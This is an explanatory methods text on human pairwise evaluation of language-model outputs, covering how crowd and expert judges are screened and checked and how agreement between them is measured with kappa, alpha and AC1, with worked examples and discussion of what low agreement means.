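Papers often leave out how they trained and checked their judges, but a thorough procedure looks like this:

1. **Set entry requirements.** Platforms let researchers filter workers by country, number of completed tasks and share of work approved. Approval rates say little, because employers rarely reject anything: by one estimate, 95% of workers on Mechanical Turk have a rate of 98% or more. Karpinska and colleagues found that location mattered more. Workers from countries where English isn't the main language gave the human stories noticeably lower ratings for coherence and relevance.

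2. **Give a qualification test.** Candidates judge a few pairs or answer questions about the guidelines before the paid work starts. *TuringAdvice* (2020), which had crowd workers compare advice from people and from models, used such an exam. It also paid at least $15 an hour and gave workers feedback.

3. **Show worked examples.** Judges in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) saw texts that met each criterion and texts that failed it before they started rating.

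4. **Hide items with known answers among the real ones.** *Locally Typical Sampling* put a check in every task and threw out the responses that failed it. *COMPASS* (2022) describes an earlier study of story writing in which crowd workers did little better than chance on such an item. With two possible answers, a single check catches a guesser only half the time. With ten checks and a pass mark of eight, about 5% of guessers get through, and so do 93% of judges who are right nine times out of ten.

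5. **Check working times.** Karpinska and colleagues removed workers whose median time was under 40 seconds per story, which cost them 42% of their ratings on average. On one day, this raised the human stories' coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33. The times that the platform reports can be badly wrong, because some workers accept many tasks at once. One worker with a reported average of 360 seconds had really spent 22. The team found this by measuring the time between one submission and the next.

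6. **Repeat some items in reverse order.** A judge who always clicks on the left would look perfectly consistent if the order stayed the same.

7. **Remove judges by a rule fixed in advance.** Clark and colleagues excluded people whose written explanations were copied from the task, contradicted their answers, ignored the instructions or were too vague to interpret. This removed 445 people, or 18.6%. The rule didn't depend on whether someone had guessed correctly, so it couldn't directly push accuracy up or down.

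Researchers should also report the result with the removed judges included, so that readers can see whether the screening changed the winner.

### The test items in the DialoGPT study

Test items that catch careless judges can also bias the result. *DialoGPT* also used its clear-cut training examples, taken from human and PersonalityChat replies, to detect spam (answers given without real effort).

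PersonalityChat was also one of the systems in the evaluation. If the human reply was the correct answer in these examples, a judge who liked PersonalityChat's style risked failing the checks, and the judges who passed had practised choosing the human reply over it. The screening may therefore partly explain why PersonalityChat lost so heavily to DialoGPT, though it would probably have lost anyway.

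Clear-cut examples also give judges no practice with closely matched pairs. Someone who has only seen pairs with an obvious winner may think "neutral" is a wrong answer. That would fit the researchers' suspicion that the examples made the results more extreme.

Taking the test items from systems outside the comparison would avoid the first problem. Adding some pairs of nearly identical texts, where a tie is the right answer, would help with the second.

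### Why not remove judges who disagree with the majority?

If researchers assume that judges who disagree with the rest are careless and remove them, agreement calculated on the same items goes up even when nobody has become more reliable.

Suppose three judges answer 20 items at random, with no ties allowed. On average, any two of them agree on half the items. If the researchers drop the judge who disagreed most often with the other two, the remaining pair agree on nearly 60% of the items on average.

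Removing judges can also change the margin by which a system wins. Suppose 70% of judges always prefer system A's short answers and 30% always prefer system B's long ones, purely because their tastes differ. A's win rate is 70%, and two judges picked at random agree 58% of the time. Removing the minority raises both figures to 100%.

It is safer to remove judges based on their performance on items with known answers, as long as those answers are beyond dispute. If researchers select judges for agreement, they should measure agreement again on items not used in the selection.

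### Two recent set-ups

The PRIMEAPE study by Mikhailov and colleagues used a small team of 15 judges who worked closely together at the data company Toloka. All had native or near-native command of the languages they judged. Each judge completed five training examples, and a team leader with a background in computational linguistics checked that they understood the task before giving them access to the real items. The leader reviewed all the work in English, French and Spanish, and judges reviewed each other's work in the other languages.

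Each pair took 12 minutes at $25 an hour, so five judgements with written reasons cost about $5 per pair. The total for all 2,205 pairs comes to about $11,000, not counting training, reviews or rejected pairs. The study's 396,900 calls to LLM judges cost an estimated $660, or somewhat more.

Judges had to reject a pair if the request needed specialist knowledge, if checking the facts took more than 15 minutes, or if either model refused to answer. These rules keep judges from guessing, but they also limit the results to fairly ordinary requests, so a model that does badly on specialist questions would not score lower for it.

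*Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recruited a much larger group, 428 people on Prolific, at $16 an hour. All were native English speakers in the United States who used chatbots regularly, had a degree and a job, and had completed over 1,000 tasks with more than 90% approved. They compared ordinary chat answers with small interactive web pages that a model built for the same request. Claude 3.7 wrote the 100 requests. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

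The interactive pages won 84% of comparisons with Claude 3.7's chat answers and 69% of those with GPT-4o's, counting ties in the total. When 76 people then each judged answers to five requests of their own, the pages won only 50.8% of comparisons, tied 8.2% and lost 41.1%.

People may be harder to impress when they need the answer. But the requests were also different, and included more personal and emotional ones. The counting method probably contributed too, because a majority vote exaggerates a lead. If each judge independently prefers the page 75% of the time, the majority of three prefers it 84% of the time. This can add at most about 10 points, so it can't explain the whole drop. Having strangers judge the same 380 requests would show how much depends on whose request it is.

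### Experts comparing professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used expert comparison on a large scale. It collected tasks from 44 occupations, along with a professional's work for each task. Other people from the same occupation then compared that work with a model's version, without being told which was which.

The experts needed at least four years of experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each comparison took over an hour, though experts could save time by ranking several versions together. The main results use nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across the 220 tasks.

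The best model in the study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons with the professionals. Experts liked its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. The experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Hiding the sources was difficult. For example, Grok's work sometimes included its name.

These scores are from October 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for one of them, GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

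Some researchers now use the tasks without the experts. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used a small Gemini model as the judge. It agreed with human experts on whether a model had at least matched the professional in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). That looks as good as the agreement between experts, but with so few comparisons the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

### Judges who ask an AI

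Judges who are paid per task can earn more by pasting both texts into a chatbot and copying its answer. In 2023, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarising task had used a language model. This figure is a poor guide to how many judges use AI today to choose between two texts, because summarising is a writing task, where AI saves a lot of effort, and chatbots have improved greatly since then.

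If many human judges use chatbots to choose their answers, a study of human preferences partly measures the chatbots' preferences, including their position bias. The problem is worst when researchers use the human judgements to test LLM judges, because the LLM judges would then seem to agree with people more than they do.

PRIMEAPE was a test of this kind, and its guidelines told judges not to use AI to write their reasons. Such requests seem to help somewhat. In a later experiment by the EPFL group, asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. Workers can still get around a copying block with a screenshot, though, and written reasons are weak evidence of human work now that chatbots can write them easily. Cheating is harder in supervised sessions, but they cost more and exclude people who can't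 attend.

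## How is agreement between judges calculated?

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer to the same question about the same item. Some of that agreement is due to chance, so most measures subtract an estimate of chance agreement. The method of estimating it varies, so the same answers can produce quite different figures.

The table shows an invented example. Three judges compared system A with system B on ten items, and each answer is a win, tie or loss for A.

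| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Wins, ties, losses | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | win | win | win | 3, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | win | win | loss | 2, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | win | loss | win | 2, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | win | win | tie | 2, 1, 0 | 1/3 |
| 7 | win | tie | loss | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 8 | loss | win | loss | 1, 0, 2 | 1/3 |
| 9 | loss | loss | loss | 0, 0, 3 | 1 |
| 10 | loss | loss | tie | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
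| All ten | | | | 17, 3, 10 | 0.57 |

Three judges form three pairs. On item 4, judges 1 and 2 agree but judge 3 disagrees with both, so one pair in three matches. For an item with m judges, of whom w said win, t said tie and l said loss, the formula is

agreement = [w(w − 1) + t(t − 1) + l(l − 1)] / m(m − 1).

Raw agreement is the average of the item scores. Here four items score 1, five score 1/3 and one scores 0, which gives 5.67 / 10 = 0.57. If judges answer separate questions about relevance, informativeness and human-likeness, each question needs its own agreement figure.

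### Subtracting chance

Suppose two judges had not read the texts and each independently picked answers at random, in the same proportions as the 30 answers in the table. They would both pick "win" with probability (17/30)² = 0.32, both pick "tie" with probability (3/30)² = 0.01, and both pick "loss" with probability (10/30)² = 0.11. They would therefore agree 44% of the time.

Most chance-corrected measures have the same form:

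(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The result is 1 if the judges always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

*Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives two reasons why raw agreement is hard to compare between studies. First, judges agree by chance more often when there are fewer possible answers. Two judges who pick each answer with equal probability agree half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three. Second, chance agreement is higher when one answer is much more common than the others.

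The same raw agreement can give very different scores after correction for chance. Based on the totals in the DialoGPT study, chance agreement on human-likeness is 46% for the close contest between the MMI variant and human replies, but 62% for DialoGPT against PersonalityChat. If the judges had agreed 70% of the time in both comparisons, agreement corrected for chance would be 0.44 and 0.21, respectively.

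Some researchers assume instead that a guesser picks every answer equally often. With three answers, chance agreement is then 1/3, and chance-corrected agreement on the ten items is 0.35. The organisers of a 2010 translation contest made this assumption and called the result kappa. Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011), in *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, recalculated it using the frequencies of the judges' actual answers, 16.8% of which were ties. Chance agreement rose from 0.333 to 0.374, and chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.487 to 0.454.

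That is a small change, but a worse flaw of assuming equal frequencies is that the score goes up if researchers add answers that nobody uses. If the judges in the example had been offered five answers and used only these three, the same data would score 0.46 instead of 0.35.

### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two judges who have both answered every item. It allows each judge to have different habits:

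chance agreement = the sum, over the possible answers, of (judge 1's share of that answer) × (judge 2's share of it).

Judge 1 gave 7 wins, no ties and 3 losses, and judge 2 gave 6 wins, 1 tie and 3 losses. The agreement expected by chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51. The judges agreed on 7 of the 10 items, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.39.

| Judges | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa |
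|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.03 |

With more than two judges, some researchers report the average of the pairwise kappas, which is 0.25 here. Artstein and Poesio prefer a version of the formula that covers all the judges together. Averaging the observed and chance columns and then applying the formula once gives 0.24. The pairwise values are still useful because they can reveal a judge who answers differently from the rest.

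Cohen's kappa requires a record of which judge gave which answer. The counts of wins, ties and losses for each item are not enough, because judges with different habits could produce the same counts.

### Fleiss' kappa

Crowdsourced studies rarely have the same three people on every item. Joseph Fleiss published a measure in 1971 that needs only the counts for each item, as long as every item has the same number of answers. It pools all the judges:

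chance agreement = the sum of the squared overall shares of each answer.

This is the calculation with the bag. Fleiss' kappa for the ten items is (0.567 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) = 0.22.

With two judges, Fleiss' kappa reduces to an older measure, Scott's pi, rather than to Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio explain that Cohen's kappa estimates how often these particular judges would agree by chance, while Fleiss' kappa estimates this for any two judges from the pool. For two judges, Cohen's kappa is never lower than Fleiss' kappa, and the two are equal if one judge chooses each answer as often as the other does.

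### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out the steps. For the ten items:

1. Count the disagreements within items. Of the 30 pairs of answers, 13 do not match, so observed disagreement is 13/30 = 0.433.
2. Take all 30 answers together, ignoring which item they belong to. They form 435 possible pairs.
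3. Count the mismatches among those. There are 17 × 3 = 51 between a win and a tie, 17 × 10 = 170 between a win and a loss, and 3 × 10 = 30 between a tie and a loss. Expected disagreement is 251/435 = 0.577.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.433 / 0.577 = 0.25.

Krippendorff's alpha differs from the Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 because its chance agreement is based on drawing two answers from the pool of all answers without putting the first one back, which makes chance matches slightly rarer. In a study with hundreds of items, the two figures are practically the same. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, equates alpha for two judges with Cohen's kappa, but alpha is close to Scott's pi.

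**Ordered answers.** All the calculations so far treat two judges who answer "win" and "tie" as disagreeing just as much as two who answer "win" and "loss". Alpha can give larger disagreements more weight. If a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the weight is the squared difference between the two scores, which is 1 for a win and a tie or a tie and a loss, and 4 for a win and a loss.

Of the 13 mismatches within items, seven are between a win and a loss, three between a win and a tie, and three between a tie and a loss. Their weights add up to 7 × 4 + 3 + 3 = 34, or 1.13 per pair of answers. Among all 435 possible pairs, the weights add up to 170 × 4 + 51 + 30 = 761, or 1.75 per pair. Alpha is 1 − 1.13 / 1.75 = 0.35.

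The agreement coefficient is higher than before because outright contradictions, where one judge chose a win and the other a loss, make up 54% of the judges' mismatches, compared with the 68% expected by chance. These scores assume a tie lies halfway between a win and a loss. Krippendorff also gives a formula that uses only the order of the answers, and it yields 0.36 here.

Weighting disagreements by their size matters more on a five-step scale, where an unweighted measure counts it as complete disagreement when one judge answers "A much better" and another answers "A slightly better". Cohen's weighted kappa is an alternative for two judges.

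**Missing answers.** Suppose judge 3 had skipped item 10. Fleiss' kappa needs three answers per item, so the researchers would have to discard the item, including its two matching answers, and kappa would fall from 0.22 to 0.20. Alpha uses every item with at least two answers, so only the answer that disagreed would be lost, and alpha would rise from 0.25 to 0.31.

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) used simulations to test how missing answers affect Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa. When half of all answers were deleted at random, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value on average, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20%. Fleiss' kappa uses only the items that every judge answered, and if five judges each skip half of 100 items at random, only about three such items remain. With 10% of answers missing, Fleiss' kappa was still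 accurate.

### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet thinks that kappa exaggerates luck. In Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, the argument is that judges guess on only some items, so only some of their answers can match by luck. His measure, AC1, estimates how much guessing there is from how evenly the answers spread over the options. With q possible answers,

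chance agreement = the sum of (share of each answer) × (1 − that share), divided by (q − 1).

For the ten items, chance agreement is (0.567 × 0.433 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.667) / 2 = 0.279, so AC1 is (0.567 − 0.279) / (1 − 0.279) = 0.40.

The table compares the measures. Raw agreement is 0.57 throughout, except where alpha weights the disagreements, so the other values differ only because the measures estimate chance agreement differently.

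| Measure | Chance agreement | Value for the ten items | Suitable data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa, all three judges together | 0.43 | 0.24 | Same judges on every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.44 | 0.22 | Same number of answers per item, judges may change |
| Alpha, unordered | 0.42 | 0.25 | Any number of judges, answers may be missing |
| Alpha, scored +1, 0, −1 | (weighted) | 0.35 | The same, with ordered answers |
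| AC1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | Any number of judges, answers may be missing; AC2 is the version for ordered answers |

AC1 is never lower than Fleiss' kappa. The two are equal when judges use all the answers equally often, and the difference grows as one answer comes to dominate. Judges who score 0.40 in one paper and 0.22 in another may therefore be equally consistent if the papers use different measures, and a label such as "fair" means little without the name of the measure.

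AC1 also goes up if researchers add answer options that no judge chooses. With five options instead of three, AC1 would be 0.50 for the same data.

For a win/tie/loss study, Krippendorff's alpha is probably the most practical choice, since it can handle skipped items and take into account that a tie falls between a win and a loss. Readers also need the raw agreement and the overall shares of wins, ties and losses, from which they can calculate Fleiss' kappa and AC1.

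### Recoding the answers after random ordering

Before comparing judges, researchers have to convert every answer into a win, tie or loss for a named system. Otherwise, if judge 1 sees system A's text on the left and judge 2 sees it on the right, both can click "left" and seem to agree while preferring different systems. Bojar and colleagues count two judges as agreeing if they put the same two systems in the same order or both call them equal.

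Comparing the positions that judges clicked, without first converting them to the texts chosen, can hide how much the judges agree. Suppose two judges prefer the same text on 90% of items, ties are not allowed, and the order of the texts is randomized separately for each judge. Half the time the judges see the same order, and 90% of their clicks match. The other half of the time they see opposite orders, so their clicks match only when they disagree, which is 10% of the time. Overall, 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50% of their clicks match, and this figure would be 50% however often the judges agreed.

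### When one system nearly always wins

Suppose two judges compare 100 pairs of texts with no ties. Both say "win" on 90 pairs, only judge 1 says "win" on five, and only judge 2 says "win" on the other five. They agree on 90% of the pairs.

Each judge said "win" 95 times and "loss" five times, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Cohen's and Fleiss' versions give the same result here, and alpha is also −0.05, but AC1 is 0.89.

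Gwet discusses a similar case with 125 patients, where two raters agreed on 94.4% of diagnoses but Scott's pi was −0.03. He regards such values as a paradox and a fault in the measures. In his simulations, 95% of cases belonged to one category and each rater guessed on 5% of cases. On average, kappa fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 39%, and AC1 by less than 1%. But the simulations assume, as AC1 does, that every answer that is not a guess is correct. This assumption fails when judges simply prefer different texts, because neither judge is guessing and neither is wrong.

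Kappa does reflect a real problem in the example. The judges never agreed on a single loss, so there is no sign that they could identify the items on which A did worse. AC1 would hardly change if the judges ignored the texts completely. Two people who each said "win" on a random 95% of items would get an AC1 of nearly 0.90.

However, careless judges are unlikely to produce that pattern in a blind comparison with random order. Someone who clicks without reading picks each system about half the time, so two such judges would agree on about half the items, not 90%. The one-sided result is therefore evidence that the judges saw a difference.

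Recoding can show this. Suppose the researchers randomly choose half of the items on which to count wins for A, and count wins for B on the rest, using the same split for both judges. The judges still agree on 90 items, but each now has about 50 wins and 50 losses, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.80. The answers haven't changed, so the two kappas, −0.05 and 0.80, must measure different things. When all wins are counted for A, kappa measures whether the judges agree on which items are the exceptions. After the recoding, it measures whether they agree more than people who ignored the texts would.

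In studies that pool many systems, a "win" often unintentionally refers to different systems in different comparisons. Bojar and colleagues' recalculation has a chance agreement of 0.374, which is what a 16.8% tie rate produces if wins and losses are equally common. A kappa from such a study is not comparable with one from a study of two unequal systems, so a paper should state which system the wins belong to.

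### Dropping ties

In the ten-item example, only one judge gave each of the three ties, so each tie disagrees with the other two judges' answers on that item. Dropping the ties removes six mismatched pairs of answers and no matching pairs. Raw agreement rises from 57% (17 of 30 pairs) to 71% (17 of 24), and alpha rises from 0.25 to 0.39.

The effect can go the other way if judges agree about what counts as a tie. Suppose two judges both call a tie on the same 40 of 100 items and guess between win and loss on the other 60. With the ties included, they agree on 70 items and kappa is 0.55. Without the ties, they agree on 30 of the remaining 60 and kappa is 0. Together, the two kappas show that the judges can tell when two texts are equally good but not which text is better.

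Judges who call many ties raise the level of chance agreement. Bojar and colleagues point out that two judges with the same raw agreement may therefore not be equally good if one of them ties most of the time.

### Measuring agreement before the vote

Researchers must calculate agreement from the judges' individual answers. Many studies reduce these answers to a majority verdict, which leaves only one answer per item and nothing to compare.

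Comparing each judge with the majority overstates agreement, because each judge's own vote helps form that majority. In the ten-item example, nine items have a majority, and 22 of the 27 answers on those items (81%) match it, while raw agreement is 57%. Three judges who guess at random between two answers would match their own majority 75% of the time on average.

A majority verdict can still be more dependable than a single judge's answer. Researchers can measure how dependable it is by having a second panel judge the same items and comparing the two panels' verdicts. James describes a measure for such combined answers, called *k-rater reliability*.

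### A confidence interval for kappa

A kappa from ten items could easily have come out differently with ten others. Zapf and colleagues estimate the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw ten items at random from the ten, putting each one back before the next draw. Keep all the judges' answers to an item together.
2. Calculate kappa for the new sample, including its chance agreement.
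3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest is the 95% confidence interval.

One such draw might contain items 1 and 9 twice and leave out items 2 and 5. That draw has a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37, compared with 0.22 for the original ten items.

Gwet's paper also gives a formula that approximates the uncertainty without resampling. For the ten items, the standard error is 0.18 and the 95% interval is about −0.14 to 0.58, so these data are compatible with both no agreement beyond chance and quite good agreement. With 100 items in the same proportions, the interval would be about 0.11 to 0.33.

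Other methods can give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Fleiss published a standard error that some software still uses, but it is valid only for testing whether kappa is zero. Krippendorff's bootstrap draws pairs of answers instead of whole items. When Zapf and colleagues tested it on simulated sets of 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

In the simulations, bootstrap intervals made by drawing whole items contained the true value close to 95% of the time, for both Fleiss' kappa and alpha. The method did best with 200 items, and somewhat worse with three judges than with five or ten. The true values ranged from 0.40 to 0.93, so the simulations are a less certain guide when agreement is as low as in the ten-item example. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also recommends bootstrapping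 for Fleiss' kappa.

Resampling items captures only the uncertainty that comes from which items were in the study. It leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judges, since different judges might have agreed more or less. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, notes this limitation in the methods then in use. Three judges provide too little information to estimate that part of the uncertainty well, so an interval from three judges is a better guide to how much those three would agree on new items than to how much three other people would.

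## What does low agreement between judges mean?

Low agreement means that judges often gave different answers about the same pair. They may have been careless, understood the question differently, seen two texts of nearly equal quality, or wanted different things from a text. Low agreement doesn't show which of these causes applies, and it doesn't rule out a real difference between the systems.

### Published values

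Four studies that had people compare pairs report these values of Fleiss' kappa:

- **0.32 for conversational replies.** In 2019, Qin and colleagues had four crowd workers compare each pair of replies from 1,000 conversations on a five-step scale.
- **0.428 for research reports.** Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had three experts pick the better of two long reports, with no ties allowed, for 5,651 pairs. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time.
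- **0.525 for generated interfaces.** Chen and colleagues had three crowd workers compare interactive web pages with chat answers or with other interfaces, and allowed ties.
- **0.71 for solutions to maths problems.** Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, had three graduate students compare 100 pairs of step-by-step solutions. The possible answers were A better, B better, both equally good and both equally bad. All three students agreed on 70 pairs and gave three different answers on only five.

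These numbers can't be used to rank the judges by how careful they were, because some tasks were harder than others. Li and colleagues showed their judges the correct final answer to each problem, and in 45 pairs exactly one solution had reached it. The judges had written instructions to prefer that solution unless it looked like a guess. Lv and colleagues made the task hard on purpose by removing weak reports and keeping the two best for each question, because a model learns little from pairs with an obvious winner.

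Kappa can also be low when judges rarely disagree, if they choose one answer far more often than the others. In one check of the materials for *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, two people gave the same answer 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010. Raw agreement is therefore worth checking before looking for causes of disagreement.

### Where "fair" and "moderate" come from

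Qin and colleagues call their 0.32 "fair", and Lv and colleagues call their 0.428 "moderate". Both words come from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, though they called its divisions arbitrary. The last column below shows the raw agreement for each range when judges use two possible answers equally often.

| Kappa | Label | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Below 50% |
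| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | 50% to 60% |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | 60% to 70% |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | 70% to 80% |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | 80% to 90% |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | 90% to 100% |

The boundary at 0.40 is arbitrary. In such a study, kappas of 0.40 and 0.41 correspond to raw agreement of 70% and 70.5%. Under Klaus Krippendorff's much stricter scale, researchers discard data below 0.67 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.80. Three of the four studies above fall below 0.67, including two that count as "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale.

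In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) compare the two scales and call the choice between them arbitrary and dependent on the task. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a guide from the University of York, also says that what counts as "good" agreement depends on what people will use the judgements for.

### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What to check | What would point to it |
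|---|---|---|
| Careless judges | Pairs with known answers, repeated pairs | A few people make most of the errors and change their answers even on easy pairs |
| Unclear instructions | Judges' reasons, a new wording tried on new pairs | Reasons show that people read the question differently, and agreement rises with the new wording |
| Nearly equal texts | Ties, strength of preference, repeated pairs | Judges report slight preferences and change their minds, but agree when the gap is wider |
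| Different wishes | Repeated pairs, each judge's choices across items | Judges hold strong opposite preferences and keep them, for example always choosing the shorter text |

Showing judges the same pair again is especially useful because it separates unstable answers from stable differences between people. Suppose ties are not allowed, two judges agree on 60% of pairs, and each judge repeats their own answer 82% of the time when they see a pair again weeks later. The 82% figure would result if each judge had a stable preference and reported it 90% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

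Two judges with opposite preferences would then agree only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If s is the share of pairs on which two judges have the same stable preference,

0.82s + 0.18(1 − s) = 0.60,

so s is about 0.66. Even if nobody ever slipped, the judges would agree on only 66% of pairs, so most of their disagreement is stable. If they had repeated their own answers only 60% of the time, slips alone could explain all of it. The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on every pair and that judges don't remember their earlier answers.

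Even when judges disagree consistently, the cause can be an unclear question that each judge reads differently. Asking judges to write down their reasons can help. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) also describes a study in which agreement improved when judges highlighted the passage behind their decision.

Rewriting the instructions is another way to test why judges disagree. In *FinGrAct* (2025), three students rated how useful explanations of fact-checks were for correcting a claim. They first tried a subset and reported anything ambiguous, and the researchers revised the instructions. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.863, which the researchers credit partly to strict rules and clear-cut labels. But the team also discussed major disagreements, and judges who discuss their answers are no longer independent. A fairer test of new instructions would use new pairs and judges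 who work alone.

### What people disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts disagreements about chatbot answers by cause, using two existing datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the paper derives preferences from those ratings. Kappa, weighted by the size of the disagreement, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

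The researchers looked for pairs where judges disagreed about the better answer and at least one of them had a strong preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and noted possible causes, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
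| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from judges' individual preferences, not their mistakes. That is plausible for length and format, since some people want a two-line answer and others want every option explained.

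However, the method favoured this conclusion. None of its ten categories covers careless judging; "errors" refers to errors in the chatbot's answer. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts, but a difference in length doesn't prove that the judges disagreed because of length. They also left out pairs with only slight preferences, which probably removed many disagreements about nearly equal texts. The study shows that strong disagreements usually have a visible possible reason, but it can't show how many would recur in a second round of judging.

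Newer results by topic fit the idea that differences in taste lower agreement. In Lv and colleagues' study, kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts.

Carelessness is probably not the main cause of the low agreement on arts questions. The experts had to match the researchers' answers on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs, and one in 20 of the later pairs was a hidden test. The arts reports may have been closer in quality, but the study has no repeated judgements that could settle this. The team also reviewed any batch of work with a kappa below 0.4, though a batch of only arts questions would probably have scored below that however careful the experts were.

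### How a system can win clearly when judges barely agree

Suppose every judge has a 60% chance of preferring system A on every pair. Two judges agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, the level expected by chance, so kappa is 0. But if four judges each compare the same 1,000 pairs, A wins about 2,400 of the 4,000 judgements. People prefer A more often, even though one judge's answer about a pair doesn't help predict another's.

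Qin and colleagues' results are a milder case. Their kappa was only 0.32, but their best system had a statistically significant lead over the model without access to the web page.

The *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, shows how much averaging several judges helps. Treat each answer as the sum of two parts: how people in general see the pair, and whatever is peculiar to that judge or that moment. If a single judge has a reliability of r, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variation in answers and the peculiar part for 1 − r. Averaging k judges leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the peculiar part by k:

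reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.32 and four judges, the formula gives 1.28 / 1.96 = 0.65. If another four judges compared the same pairs, the two panels' averages should correlate at about 0.65. Getting above 0.8 would take nine judges per pair. For the other three studies, using a panel of three judges would raise the correlation from 0.428 to 0.69, from 0.525 to 0.77 and from 0.71 to 0.88.

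These estimates are rough because they use kappa to approximate the reliability of a single judge. Qin and colleagues' judges chose from five ordered answers, and Fleiss' kappa ignores the order, so their true reliability may have been higher.

Comparing systems also averages over items, which reduces noise even more. Score each win as +1, each neutral answer as 0 and each loss as −1. The best system's average score against the model that could not see the page is 0.442 − 0.296 = 0.146. At a reliability of 0.32, the four-judge averages for individual pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.59, so we can learn very little from a single pair. The average over 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.59 / √1000 = 0.019, far smaller than the lead of 0.146.

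Low agreement is therefore a bigger problem for someone who needs the right answer for each pair, for example to train a model, than for someone comparing two systems. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) shows the same contrast in a different task, where people marked errors in generated texts. Alpha was 0.37 for individual words or parts of words, but agreement was high on how many incorrect facts each system produced. Even after averaging, however, agreement on "misleading" passages was near zero or negative.

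### Should researchers insist on high agreement?

Amidei and colleagues don't think low agreement is always a fault in the evaluation. Readers differ in background knowledge, education and ideas about language, and a system that writes for people has to cope with that variety. If researchers tighten the guidelines until all judges give the same answer, they may reward text that fits the guidelines better than it suits readers. Amidei, Piwek and Willis had already warned in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* (2018) that focusing too much on reducing disagreement could favour text that is less like natural human language.

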